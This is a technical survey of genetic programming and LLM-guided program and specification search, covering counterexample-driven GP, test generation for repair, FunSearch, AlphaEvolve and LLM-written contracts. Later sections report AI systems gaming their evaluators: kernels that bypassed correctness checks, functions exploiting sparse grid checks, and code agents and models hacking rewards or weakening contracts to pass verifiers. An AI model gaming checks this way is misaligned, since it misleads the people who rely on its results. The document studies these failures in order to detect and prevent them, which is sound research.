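Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan introduced counterexample-driven GP in 2017. It evolves programs from a formal specification supplied by the user instead of a fixed list of examples. When a candidate does well on the current training cases, a solver looks for an input on which it violates the specification. Any input found becomes a new training case, and the search ends when the solver proves that none exists.

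For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification is

```
result >= x and result >= y and (result == x or result == y)
```

Suppose the search starts with two training cases, max(3, 1) = 3 and max(5, 2) = 5. The program "return x" gets both right. The solver finds that the program returns 0 for the input (0, 1), which breaks the second condition. The specification allows only 1 for that input, so max(0, 1) = 1 becomes the third case.

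| Program | Passes at first | Passes after the new case | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| return x | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | fails on (0, 1) |
| return y | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | not needed |
| if x = 0 return 1, otherwise return x | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | fails on (2, 7) |
| if x > y return x, otherwise return y | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | proved correct |

The third program has memorised the new case, and in ordinary GP it would tie with the correct one. Here, the solver finds another counterexample to it. A random held-out case might also have exposed the error, but the solver looks specifically for inputs that make the current candidate fail, and the search ends only when a candidate is proved correct. Krawiec and his co-authors reported that their method typically found correct programs faster, and with fewer tests, than the methods they compared it with.

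The proof is only as good as the specification, which somebody has to write first. This method therefore can't help people who use GP because they don't have a specification. EPIcuRus could send its assumptions to a model checker only because engineers had already written the requirement. GAssert gets counterexamples from OASIs without a formal specification, but it has to assume that the program's current behaviour is correct.

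### Generated tests for 224 Java bugs

Program repair has the same difficulty. A tool like EvoSuite can generate many new inputs, but it takes the expected outputs from the program it is testing, which in this case has a bug.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an `add` function that wrongly subtracts when its first argument is 10. EvoSuite would generate a correct test for the input (5, 5), expecting 10, but its test for (10, 8) would expect 2, so a correct repair would fail it.

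They tried two ways of using generated tests on 224 bugs from four Java projects. The first, for jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, collects every patch that passes the original tests, runs the generated tests on each, and returns the patch that fails the fewest.

This can favour a bad patch. Suppose the original failing test for `add` was (10, 3), which should give 13. One patch always adds. Another adds for (10, 3) but still subtracts for every other input that starts with 10. The generated test for (10, 8) expects 2, so the good patch fails it, and the bad patch passes and is selected. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the patch that fixes the least.

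Without the generated tests, jGenProg had found patches for 27 of the bugs, and five were correct. With them, it often chose a different patch, but in 30 runs per bug it never found a correct patch for any of the other 22. For the five bugs it had already patched correctly, only 91 of 150 runs returned a correct patch. Part of that loss was due to chance, because the runs used different random seeds and some found no patch at all.

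The second method was for Nopol, which repairs conditions in "if" statements by turning the tests into logical constraints for a solver. The method adds the generated tests one at a time and keeps each one only if Nopol can still find a patch. It assumes that the tests it discards probably contradict the original ones.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, studied this method in more detail on the same bugs. Nopol had found patches for 42 of them, but only two were correct. Among the others, 19 introduced regressions, meaning they broke something that used to work. Thirteen were incomplete fixes, which still gave wrong answers on some of the inputs affected by the bug. Another six had both problems.

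Generated tests reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 patches and removed all of them in six. They had little effect on incomplete fixes, improving two, worsening two and leaving nine unchanged. The two improvements were small. For example, one patch had failed 21 of the tests for the bug, and the new versions failed about 20 on average.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the expected outputs come from. On inputs that the bug doesn't affect, the old program gives correct outputs, so tests based on it can detect a regression. On inputs that the bug does affect, all the new tests expect wrong outputs. The method can discard such a test only if the original tests already rule out the behaviour it requires, and in that case extra tests were hardly needed. A better generator or filter wouldn't solve this problem, because neither can supply correct outputs that nobody has specified.

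Generated tests turned only one wrong patch into a correct one. The buggy program raised an error when a product was 0 or greater, but should have done so only when it was greater than 0. Nopol first added a condition that the product be less than 0. The two conditions can't both hold, so the error could never occur and the patch had in effect deleted the check. With generated tests, Nopol usually required the product to differ from 0 instead, which is correct. The old program presumably gave these tests the right expected results, because it handled positive products correctly.

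Generated tests also caught mistakes that people had missed. Three of the five Nopol patches that an earlier study had judged correct failed some of these tests. But 14 patches passed every generated test, even with the expected outputs corrected, and the researchers still found them to be wrong when they read the code.

### Questions that separate two formulas

A person who knows what the program is for can supply the missing answers, but won't want to label thousands of cases. The trick is to ask only about cases on which the remaining candidates disagree. Two postconditions for `abs` had perfect scores on the six training pairs:

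```
result == 3 or result == -x
result >= 0 and (result == x or result == -x)
```

The two formulas disagree about (5, 5), so asking whether 5 is an acceptable absolute value of 5 eliminates one of them, in this case the first. A question about (4, −4) would also help, but one about (−7, 7) would not, because both formulas accept it.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner for temporal formulas built around this idea. The learner lists every formula up to some size that agrees with the answers so far, picks one as its hypothesis and compares it with another. If some sequence of events satisfies one formula and violates the other, the learner asks the person whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer removes every formula that disagrees with it, including at least one of the two being compared. If no such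 sequence exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the learner keeps its hypothesis and drops the other formula without asking.

In their example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. At one point, the learner's hypothesis is that every pickup is followed by a later delivery, and the rival hypothesis is the correct rule. The learner queries the user about the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver. The sequence satisfies the learner's hypothesis because a delivery comes after both pickups, but the user rejects the sequence, so the correct rule becomes the new hypothesis.

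The learner can also request a hint in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. In this example, it needed 16 labelled sequences with a hint and 20 without one.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival formula, it identified all 36, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. It needed an average of 6.2 questions after an initial ten labelled sequences, or 2.5 when the questions covered only sequences that could occur in a given environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect hints never prevented the learner from identifying the formula, as long as they affected only the order in which it tried rivals.

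A simulated teacher labelled all of these sequences correctly. A person might make mistakes, and one wrong label would permanently remove the correct formula. Still, deciding whether a robot may pick up two objects in a row is probably much easier than judging a whole formula, which developers do badly. Some earlier learners relied on judgments of whole formulas, and on a counterexample when the formula was wrong.

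The guarantee also requires the correct formula to be among those the learner lists. If it isn't, the last formula left may only be the least wrong of those listed. Roy and Huang therefore include a final check on new random sequences. A formula that is wrong on more than 5% of sequences has less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the person on 59 random ones in a row. This check requires many more answers from the person than finding the formula did.

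The same kind of question would work with GP. The search could evolve a set of high-scoring candidates, look for a case on which they disagree, ask the person about it, and add the answer to the training data. Unlike the learner's complete list, a population may contain no correct formula, so agreement among its members would be only weak evidence that they are correct.

### Computing the strongest specification

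Training cases may be unnecessary if the aim is only to describe what existing code does. *LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) computes specifications from the code itself. The user supplies the program and a specification language, which is much like the grammar in grammar-guided GP.

The method looks for the strongest properties in that language that hold for every run of the program. For a function that reverses a list, "the output is no longer than the input" is true, but "the output and the input have the same length" is stronger. It finds such properties in a loop:

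1. Propose a property that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones.
2. Look for a real behaviour of the program that the property rejects. If there is one, add it to the positive examples and propose another property.
3. Look for a property that still accepts every positive example but rejects something more. If there is one, add the newly rejected behaviour to the negative examples and continue with that property.
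4. Stop when neither check finds anything.

The second step prevents false alarms and the third prevents vacuous answers. For `abs`, the formula "result is 2, 0 or 3" would fail the second step as soon as the solver tried x = 5. If the grammar lacked `-x`, the method could still prove that the result equals x when x is positive and is at least 0 otherwise. GP could also find this formula, but it wouldn't prove it.

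Park and colleagues also compute the weakest conditions that guarantee an outcome is possible. Their example is a function that multiplies its input by a and returns the remainder after division by M. Every output is between 0 and M − 1, but some of those values may never occur. All of them can occur if M is prime and a is a nonzero number smaller than M. For a program without random choices, the same method can be used to look for the weakest precondition that guarantees a requirement. EPIcuRus uses GP to search for this kind of precondition.

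The tool's proofs cover only programs with bounded inputs, loops and recursion. A property could therefore hold for every list within the limit and fail for a longer one, as EvoSpex's false assertions did. The method also describes what the code does, including its bugs, as do the tools that infer assertions from test runs.

GP is unnecessary when a solver can analyse the program and the language is small enough to search completely. The grammar for `abs` has about 16.8 million formulas with three tests, so a computer could list them all, much as Roy and Huang's learner does with its millions of candidates. But their learner has to store every smaller formula to build the larger ones, so its memory use grows with the number of formulas. Long formulas with many numerical constants, like the satellite's ten-term assumption, are far too numerous to list. GP is also useful when there is no code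 to analyse, as with recordings of a patient's breathing.

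## Does the search exploit its evaluator less when a language model proposes the changes?

Genetic programming makes its changes at random, so most of the children are useless. Since 2023, several systems have kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the children, as Eureka does for reward functions. These systems also exploit their evaluators, although a model that can read the task ought to avoid absurd answers, such as GenProg's "repair" of a sorting program, which made it return an empty list.

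### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch as a method for finding new solutions in mathematics and computer science. One target was the cap set problem. It asks how many points you can choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three of them lie on a line. The paper in *Nature*, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), pairs a pretrained language model with an evaluator in the following loop:

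1. A person writes the evaluator and a program that builds a solution, and leaves one function for the search to improve. For cap sets, this function gives every point a priority. The rest of the program goes through the points in that order and adds each one that doesn't complete a line.
2. FunSearch takes a few high-scoring versions of the function from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new version.
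4. The evaluator runs the program with the new version and scores the result. FunSearch discards versions that crash or break the rules.
5. The others go into the database. It consists of several separate populations, called islands, so one early success can't take over the whole search.

FunSearch built larger cap sets than anyone had found before, and it improved the rules for packing items into as few bins as possible.

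AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reproduce a comparison of the two systems from the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
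| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from a better model | none | yes |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, context and feedback |

The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data, reports that the system can use islands or a method called MAP-Elites to keep its population varied. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

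Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a solution rather than programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the language model can start a search through millions of solutions. The evolved program may be incomprehensible, but the solution it finds is an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can check.

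When a language model proposes the changes, a fixed evaluator still selects programs much as it does in GP. The language model can read what the user wants, but the evaluator contains only what somebody wrote into it, so a program that scores well by exploiting the evaluator becomes a parent like any other high-scoring program.

The score also still has to guide the search. One of the problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, just as GenProg's tests gave none for a partial repair. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which worked better and faster.

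### What the model already knows

A language model rarely writes gibberish. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each prompt to a model ten more times. For the typical prompt, every new program ran and the evaluator accepted it. The new programs were almost never identical to the original best program, but they recovered a median of 76% of its score. These prompts had already worked once, so the average edit is probably worse.

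The model also brings in knowledge that nobody put in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, it found a set that matched a published one almost everywhere, although they hadn't given it the paper. The model may have worked this out or remembered it from training, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

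Another experiment searched for Nikodym sets, which are related, in a grid with q points per side. The best known sets leave out about q^1.5 points. Without any hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it, which is a hint that random crossover can't use. AlphaEvolve went on to find several sets of that size.

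AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. When the researchers wanted a rule that worked for every size, they scored each program on many sizes at once. A high score on these sizes doesn't prove that the rule always works. For the three-dimensional Kakeya sets, one AI system wrote a proof and another turned it into a form that a computer could check. The researchers checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

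Several open-source systems now work in a similar way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, using models anyone can download. Its system also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems under the same budget. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes open problems, including one by Donald Knuth, that people solved by working with a language model directly, without evolutionary search.

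### Growth, repetition and held-out scores

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming contest problems, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

Programs grew less than we might expect from GP. In the mathematical runs, the best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs were long at the start and stayed about the same length. But 100 rounds may be too few for serious bloat.

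The models also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results by mixing in a cheaper model, and they suspect that its worse ideas helped because they were different.

Much of the effort went into adjusting constants, which is a poor use of a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used Bayesian optimisation to set their constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. The result matched or beat the full run's best score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. In one case it scored 0.886, while the full run had reached only 0.521. ROGE uses evolution to choose the structure and an optimiser to set the constants, an approach that would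 probably suit these systems too.

For the contest problems, the researchers compared the public scores used during the search with scores on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. There were only 30 run-problem pairs, so the difference between the two systems may be luck.

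These results don't show whether a language model overfits less than random changes do, because all four systems use language models. Hernandez and colleagues compared GPT-4o with PushGP, but GPT-4o wrote each program in one attempt, without evolution. A fair test would give random operators and a language model the same evaluator, starting programs and number of evaluations, then compare the winning programs on held-out cases. A language model might also add little to simpler kinds of search, since Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

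### Fast programs that skipped the check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The evaluator was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right output and then measure its speed. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

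Outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't reproduce the gains. Within days, Sakana admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the correctness check. In its statement, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana credited a reader with finding the problem. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to the system marking its own homework. Sakana then tightened its evaluation code and said it would revise the paper.

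Rewarding speed is particularly dangerous when the correctness check is weak, because a program that skips the work is very fast. The claimed gains should have been a warning. Sakana's staff had tested the kernels before the announcement, but rerunning a flawed evaluator gives the same wrong answer.

### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

Mathematical problems look safer, because the evaluator can check the solution directly. In a packing problem in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), for example, the evaluator calculates the radius of the circles from their centres, so a program can't simply report a large radius.

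Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that checks only finitely many points leaves gaps for the search to exploit.

Suppose that an evaluator tests whether a function is positive between 0 and 1 by checking it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of these points, but −1 halfway between them. A grid ten times finer would detect the negative values, but would still accept cos(2000πx). It's safer to calculate a guaranteed lower bound for the function on each interval, or to prove that the function is positive.

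Georgiev and colleagues also mention unreliable answers from cheap language models as a source of loopholes, and say that the search sometimes drifts towards trivial solutions. Their remedy is to design the evaluator carefully. Setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average. But the experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues had the advantage of choosing problems from the mathematical literature, where somebody had usually already stated the goal precisely.

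### How often it happens

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often gains on public tasks carry over to held-out tasks. Language models repeatedly rewrote code to improve its results on the public tasks, and the researchers then ran the code on the held-out ones. In 73.8% of attempts to optimise graphics kernels and 46.8% of attempts at contest problems, the public score improved but the held-out result didn't. The share of such attempts rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

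The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its measure can't distinguish overfitting from evaluator exploitation. Code tuned too closely to the public tasks fails on the held-out ones, and so does code with an exploit that works only on the public ones. The measure would count an exploit that also works on the held-out tasks as a real improvement.

The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a growing number of cases in which leading models exploited the evaluation system instead of improving the code. The models were working on GSO, a set of realistic tasks in which a model has to make software run faster. GSO's creators built a detector to find these cases.

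Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, checked 1,968 tasks that test whether a model can use a command line. Given only the task description, leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) by exploiting the evaluator. To fix this, the researchers have an attacker search for exploits while a fixer repairs the evaluator. The method resembles GAssert's loop with OASIs, except that this loop improves the evaluator.

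### Does understanding the goal help?

A language model may exploit its evaluator less because it knows what people mean by "sort this list", so it won't seriously consider returning an empty list. GP has no such knowledge and will try anything its operators can produce. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, offers some support for this view. Models cheated much more on a few ambiguous problems, such as those where several answers fit the description but the tests accept only one. This may be because the models didn't know what people wanted. But an honest program also had little chance of passing those tests, so cheating may have been the only way to succeed.

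The pessimistic view is that a model that understands the task can also understand the evaluator. GP finds exploits by accident, and usually only when no step towards them lowers the score. If an exploit takes five lines that do nothing unless all five are present, random changes will hardly ever produce it. A language model can write all five in one edit. The same ability helps it write programs that solve the task as intended, but Zhong and colleagues show that models can find exploits with very little information.

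More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce cheating either. The blog post *reward hacking* reports that when about 80 open-weight models attempted hard Python problems, the models that reason before answering cheated far more than the others.

Both views can be right because they concern different parts of the loop. Suppose two of the ten programs in a population exploit the evaluator and have a fitness of 4, while the other eight don't exploit it and have a fitness of 1. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, the two that exploit the evaluator produce half of the children. If those children inherit the exploit, its share of the population goes from 20% to 50% in one generation.

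A language model could recognise the exploit and remove it while rewriting the program. In this example, the exploit spreads unless the model removes it from more than 60% of the children that would have inherited it. If the model also adds exploits to programs that lack them, it has to remove even more. So even if the model usually removes the exploit, it can still spread under a bad evaluator, because selection favours the programs that keep it.

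The study of code agents tested something close to this by having the models review their own work, either at random times or after a suspicious jump in the score. For graphics kernels, this lowered the rate of false improvements by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. For contest problems, it brought no consistent reduction and in some settings made things worse. Models can evidently notice some of the problem when prompted, but not reliably enough to make up for a weak evaluator.

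### Does variety favour seeking the score?

The calculation about cheats is an instance of Price's theorem, which Poli and McPhee used to predict program size. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to language models trained by reinforcement learning. For any trait,

```
change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + average of w × (change in trait)
```

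For GP, w is a program's fitness divided by the average fitness, and the last term covers changes between parent and child. With the cheats, the covariance is 0.3, and the last term is −0.5 times the share of exploits that the model removes. In reinforcement learning, w is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of a response. A trait that earns no reward can therefore still spread if it tends to occur in rewarded responses.

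Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. If most hints are right, following them usually earns the reward, so training could teach the model to follow wrong hints too. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in this tendency. This match mainly confirms that the estimates are accurate, because the equation itself is true by algebra.

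*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler model, explains why this could happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in training, half by learning the task itself and half by reasoning about the grader. With a single task, each approach gets 500 attempts of practice. With 100 unrelated tasks, the skill specific to each task gets only five, but reasoning about the grader still gets 500 if that practice carries over between tasks. The post assumes that it does, and that getting better at the task doesn't help the model reason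 about the grader. It calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

The evidence on whether training makes models seek reward is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both studies varied the amount of training and not the amount of variety, so neither tests the prediction directly.

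The prediction only partly carries over to evolutionary selection. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select programs and leave the language model unchanged, and a program that packs circles has no representation of its score. But an exploit, like a strategy, can work across tasks. Deleting the files of correct answers, as one GenProg candidate did, would have worked for any task with the same evaluator. If a search scores each program on 100 tasks through the same faulty code, one exploit raises the score on all of them, while a program that doesn't cheat has to solve each one. Giving every task its own independently written checker reduces the advantage of cheating, because an exploit for one checker won't work on the other 99.

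Using a variety of problems can also favour good general strategies. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when AlphaEvolve worked on a family of related problems at once, such as arranging different numbers of points in different dimensions. A method that does well on one of these problems is often a good starting point for the others.

The prediction matters more for the model that writes the changes. If reinforcement learning has trained that model to look for what the grader rewards, it will do so in every program it edits. Some newer systems, such as ThetaEvolve, also continue to train the model during the search, so the prediction applies directly to them.

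## How good are specifications written by language models?

Besides programs and reward functions, language models can write specifications. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, describe the usual method as a loop of guessing, verifying and refining:

1. The model reads a program, a description of what the program should do, or both. It writes a contract, which consists of preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants.
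2. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract for every input. Some systems run tests instead.
3. If the proof fails, the system either deletes the conditions that failed or sends the error messages to the model, which rewrites them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the verifier accepts the contract or the system runs out of attempts.

In GP terms, the model supplies the variation and the verifier supplies the fitness, which is only ever a yes or a no.

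### SpecGen mutates contracts that fail

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a GP-like stage to this loop. The tool writes contracts for Java programs. GPT-3.5 receives four worked examples and the program, then gets up to ten rounds of feedback from a verifier called OpenJML. SpecGen passes on one error message per round and adds written advice about common mistakes.

GPT-3.5 often got the structure of a condition right but chose the wrong operator, so when the conversation with the model fails, SpecGen changes the operators in the failed contract.

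| Kind of change | Example | Score per change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | `<` becomes `<=` | −1 |
| Logic | "and" becomes "or" | −2 |
| Arithmetic | `+` becomes `-` | −4 |
| Quantifier | "for all" becomes "there exists" | −4 |

SpecGen generates every combination of changes to each condition and tries the version with the highest total score first. For `x < n + 1`, it would try `x <= n + 1` (−1) before `x < n - 1` (−4) and `x <= n - 1` (−5). The verifier checks all the conditions together, using one version of each. SpecGen replaces each rejected version with the one that has the next highest score, drops a condition when it has no versions left, and stops when the verifier accepts everything that remains. The search uses no crossover or randomness, and the scores measure only how far a version is from what the model wrote.

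SpecGen was tested on 385 programs: 265 from a verification competition, most of them without loops, and 120 that make up a new benchmark called SpecGenBench. A program counted as a success if the verifier accepted a contract in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Successes out of 385 |
|---|---|
| Daikon | 72 |
| Houdini, which fills in templates and deletes what the verifier refutes | 98 |
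| GPT-3.5 with four examples and no feedback | 164 |
| GPT-3.5 with conversation only | 218 |
| AutoSpec, which has a model write a contract for each part of the program | 247 |
| SpecGen | 279 |

The mutation stage added 61 programs to the 218 from conversation alone, for a total of 279. Without comparison changes, the total fell to 223, and without logic changes to 235. Removing quantifier or arithmetic changes reduced it less, to 259 and 262 respectively. These losses add up to more than 61 because some programs needed several kinds of change. Ma, Liu and colleagues also report that a single attempt succeeded 60% of the time on average, but their figures for the separate groups of programs imply about 49%.

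GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so newer models should write better first drafts. What counts as a success is a more lasting problem. Suppose a model writes this postcondition for `abs`:

```
result >= 0 and result == x
```

The verifier rejects it because it is false for x = −2. Changing the comparisons doesn't help, since `result == x` fails for negative inputs and `result != x` fails for positive ones. Changing "and" to "or" gives

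```
result >= 0 or result == x
```

and the verifier accepts that. But this postcondition permits (−2, −2), (0, 1) and (3, 4), which are all three of the invalid pairs from the original `abs` example. SpecGen would record a success. If the verifier rejects every version of every condition, SpecGen ends with an empty contract, which any program satisfies.

Many of the accepted contracts were much better than this. Fifteen PhD students rated contracts for 15 programs and gave SpecGen's an average of 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.83 for experts' contracts and 2.32 for those from Daikon and Houdini. However, the researchers chose programs that all three tools could handle, such as swapping two numbers, so the ratings are weak evidence of how good SpecGen's contracts are for harder programs.

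### Why a verifier's approval isn't enough

A verifier proves that a program satisfies its contract. The postcondition "true" always passes, so a model that has to revise a contract until the proof succeeds can do so by weakening the contract.

*Spec-Harness* tested SpecGen, AutoSpec and a third set of prompts with six language models, along with Daikon and Houdini, on 782 Java methods. The verifier accepted 14,936 contracts, of which 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the verifier had checked the wrong code. The worst case was AutoSpec with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open model, and a prompt without examples. On one benchmark, all 255 of its outputs that the verifier accepted were the original program with no contract.

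A contract is also empty if no valid input satisfies its precondition, because the postcondition then never applies to a valid run. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate, 94% on SpecGenBench, but 90.7% of its accepted contracts with a postcondition had a precondition that ruled out every valid input.

The same researchers tried evolving the prompts, using an optimiser called GEPA with GPT-4o. A contract scored 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.3 if one condition failed, 0.1 if more than one failed, and 0 if it had a syntax error. GEPA improved the weakest prompt, but none of the evolved prompts beat the best one written by hand. A higher score would have been weak evidence of better contracts, because an empty contract also scores 1.

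### Soundness and completeness

A specification's quality has two measures, soundness and completeness. Soundness is the share of correct behaviour that the specification accepts, so false alarms lower it. Completeness is the share of incorrect behaviour that it rejects, so missed faults lower it.

Take a program that sorts lists of three numbers, where each number is 1, 2 or 3. There are 27 possible inputs. Each has one correct output and 26 incorrect ones of the same length and range, for a total of 27 correct pairs and 702 incorrect pairs. Here are four contracts:

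```
vacuous:     true
partial:     sorted(output)
full:        sorted(output) and same_elements(input, output)
too strong:  strictly_increasing(output) and same_elements(input, output)
```

The condition `same_elements` requires every number to occur equally often in both lists.

| Contract | Correct pairs accepted | Soundness | Incorrect pairs rejected | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 27 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
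| Partial | 27 | 100% | 459 | 65% |
| Full | 27 | 100% | 702 | 100% |
| Too strong | 6 | 22% | 702 | 100% |

Ten of the 27 possible outputs are in order, so for each input the partial contract accepts the right answer and nine wrong ones. A program that always returned (1, 1, 1) would satisfy it. The contract that is too strong rejects the right answer whenever a number repeats. A verifier could prove that a correct sorting program satisfies every contract here except that one.

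Completeness also depends on where the incorrect examples come from. If a tool makes them by rearranging the correct output, they are all out of order and the partial contract scores 100%. If the tool deletes elements instead, what remains is still in order and the partial contract scores 0%.

In 2024, Endres and colleagues used the same two checks to judge postconditions that language models wrote from descriptions in ordinary language: whether each postcondition accepted valid outputs, and whether it rejected outputs from buggy programs. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) uses a verifier for both checks and counts a contract as complete only if it catches every mutant. By that standard, the partial contract would be incomplete if even one mutant lost an element.

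When *Spec-Harness* applied both measures to postconditions, only 35.6% of the contracts the verifier had accepted scored at least 75% on each. Another 18.9% accepted every valid run but rejected fewer than a quarter of the altered outputs. With SpecGen's best setup, the verifier accepted contracts for 68% of the tasks in SpecGenBench, but only 44% of the tasks had a contract that did well on both measures. On a larger benchmark, these figures were 37% and 11%. The newest of the six models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. The scoring matched the joint judgment of two human raters on only 67 of 100 contracts.

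### Results from newer models

Chen and colleagues tested whether models can write more advanced contracts, which use helper functions, lemmas and axioms. For example, basic conditions can't easily describe a program that adds up the digits of a number, but a recursive helper function can. The researchers tested six models on 49 C programs and ran each setup five times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model. When it could rewrite failed conditions, the verifier accepted a contract at least once for 47 programs with basic conditions and 48 with helper functions and lemmas. GPT-5 gained more from the advanced features, rising from 32 programs with basic conditions to 40 with no restrictions when the system deleted failed conditions. Rewriting led to more successes than deleting but took about twice as long. Both models are now out of date.

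The researchers added code that calls each function, and the contract had to be strong enough to prove properties of that code. This makes it harder for an empty contract to pass. But the verifier assumes that axioms are true, so a bad one can let anything through. Suppose a model defines the number of digits in n by the axiom

```
digits(n) = 1 + digits(n / 10)
```

and forgets to exclude n = 0. Dividing 0 by 10 gives 0, so the axiom implies that digits(0) equals 1 + digits(0). From that contradiction, a verifier can prove any contract. Chen and colleagues warn about misused axioms, but they measured success by the verifier's verdict, which can't reveal one.

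Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested contracts on examples instead. They gave models 581 programming contest problems in ordinary language and asked for preconditions and postconditions in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The correct examples came mostly from the contest website's official tests. The incorrect ones came mainly from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break each other's programs. (The paper uses "soundness" and "completeness" the other way round.)

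| Model | Accepted every correct example | Also rejected every incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Almost a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. Three open models solved between 21.5% and 25.5% of the tasks. Stronger models have since replaced all the leading models in this comparison.

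Writing the specification seems to be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where it had written a wrong specification.

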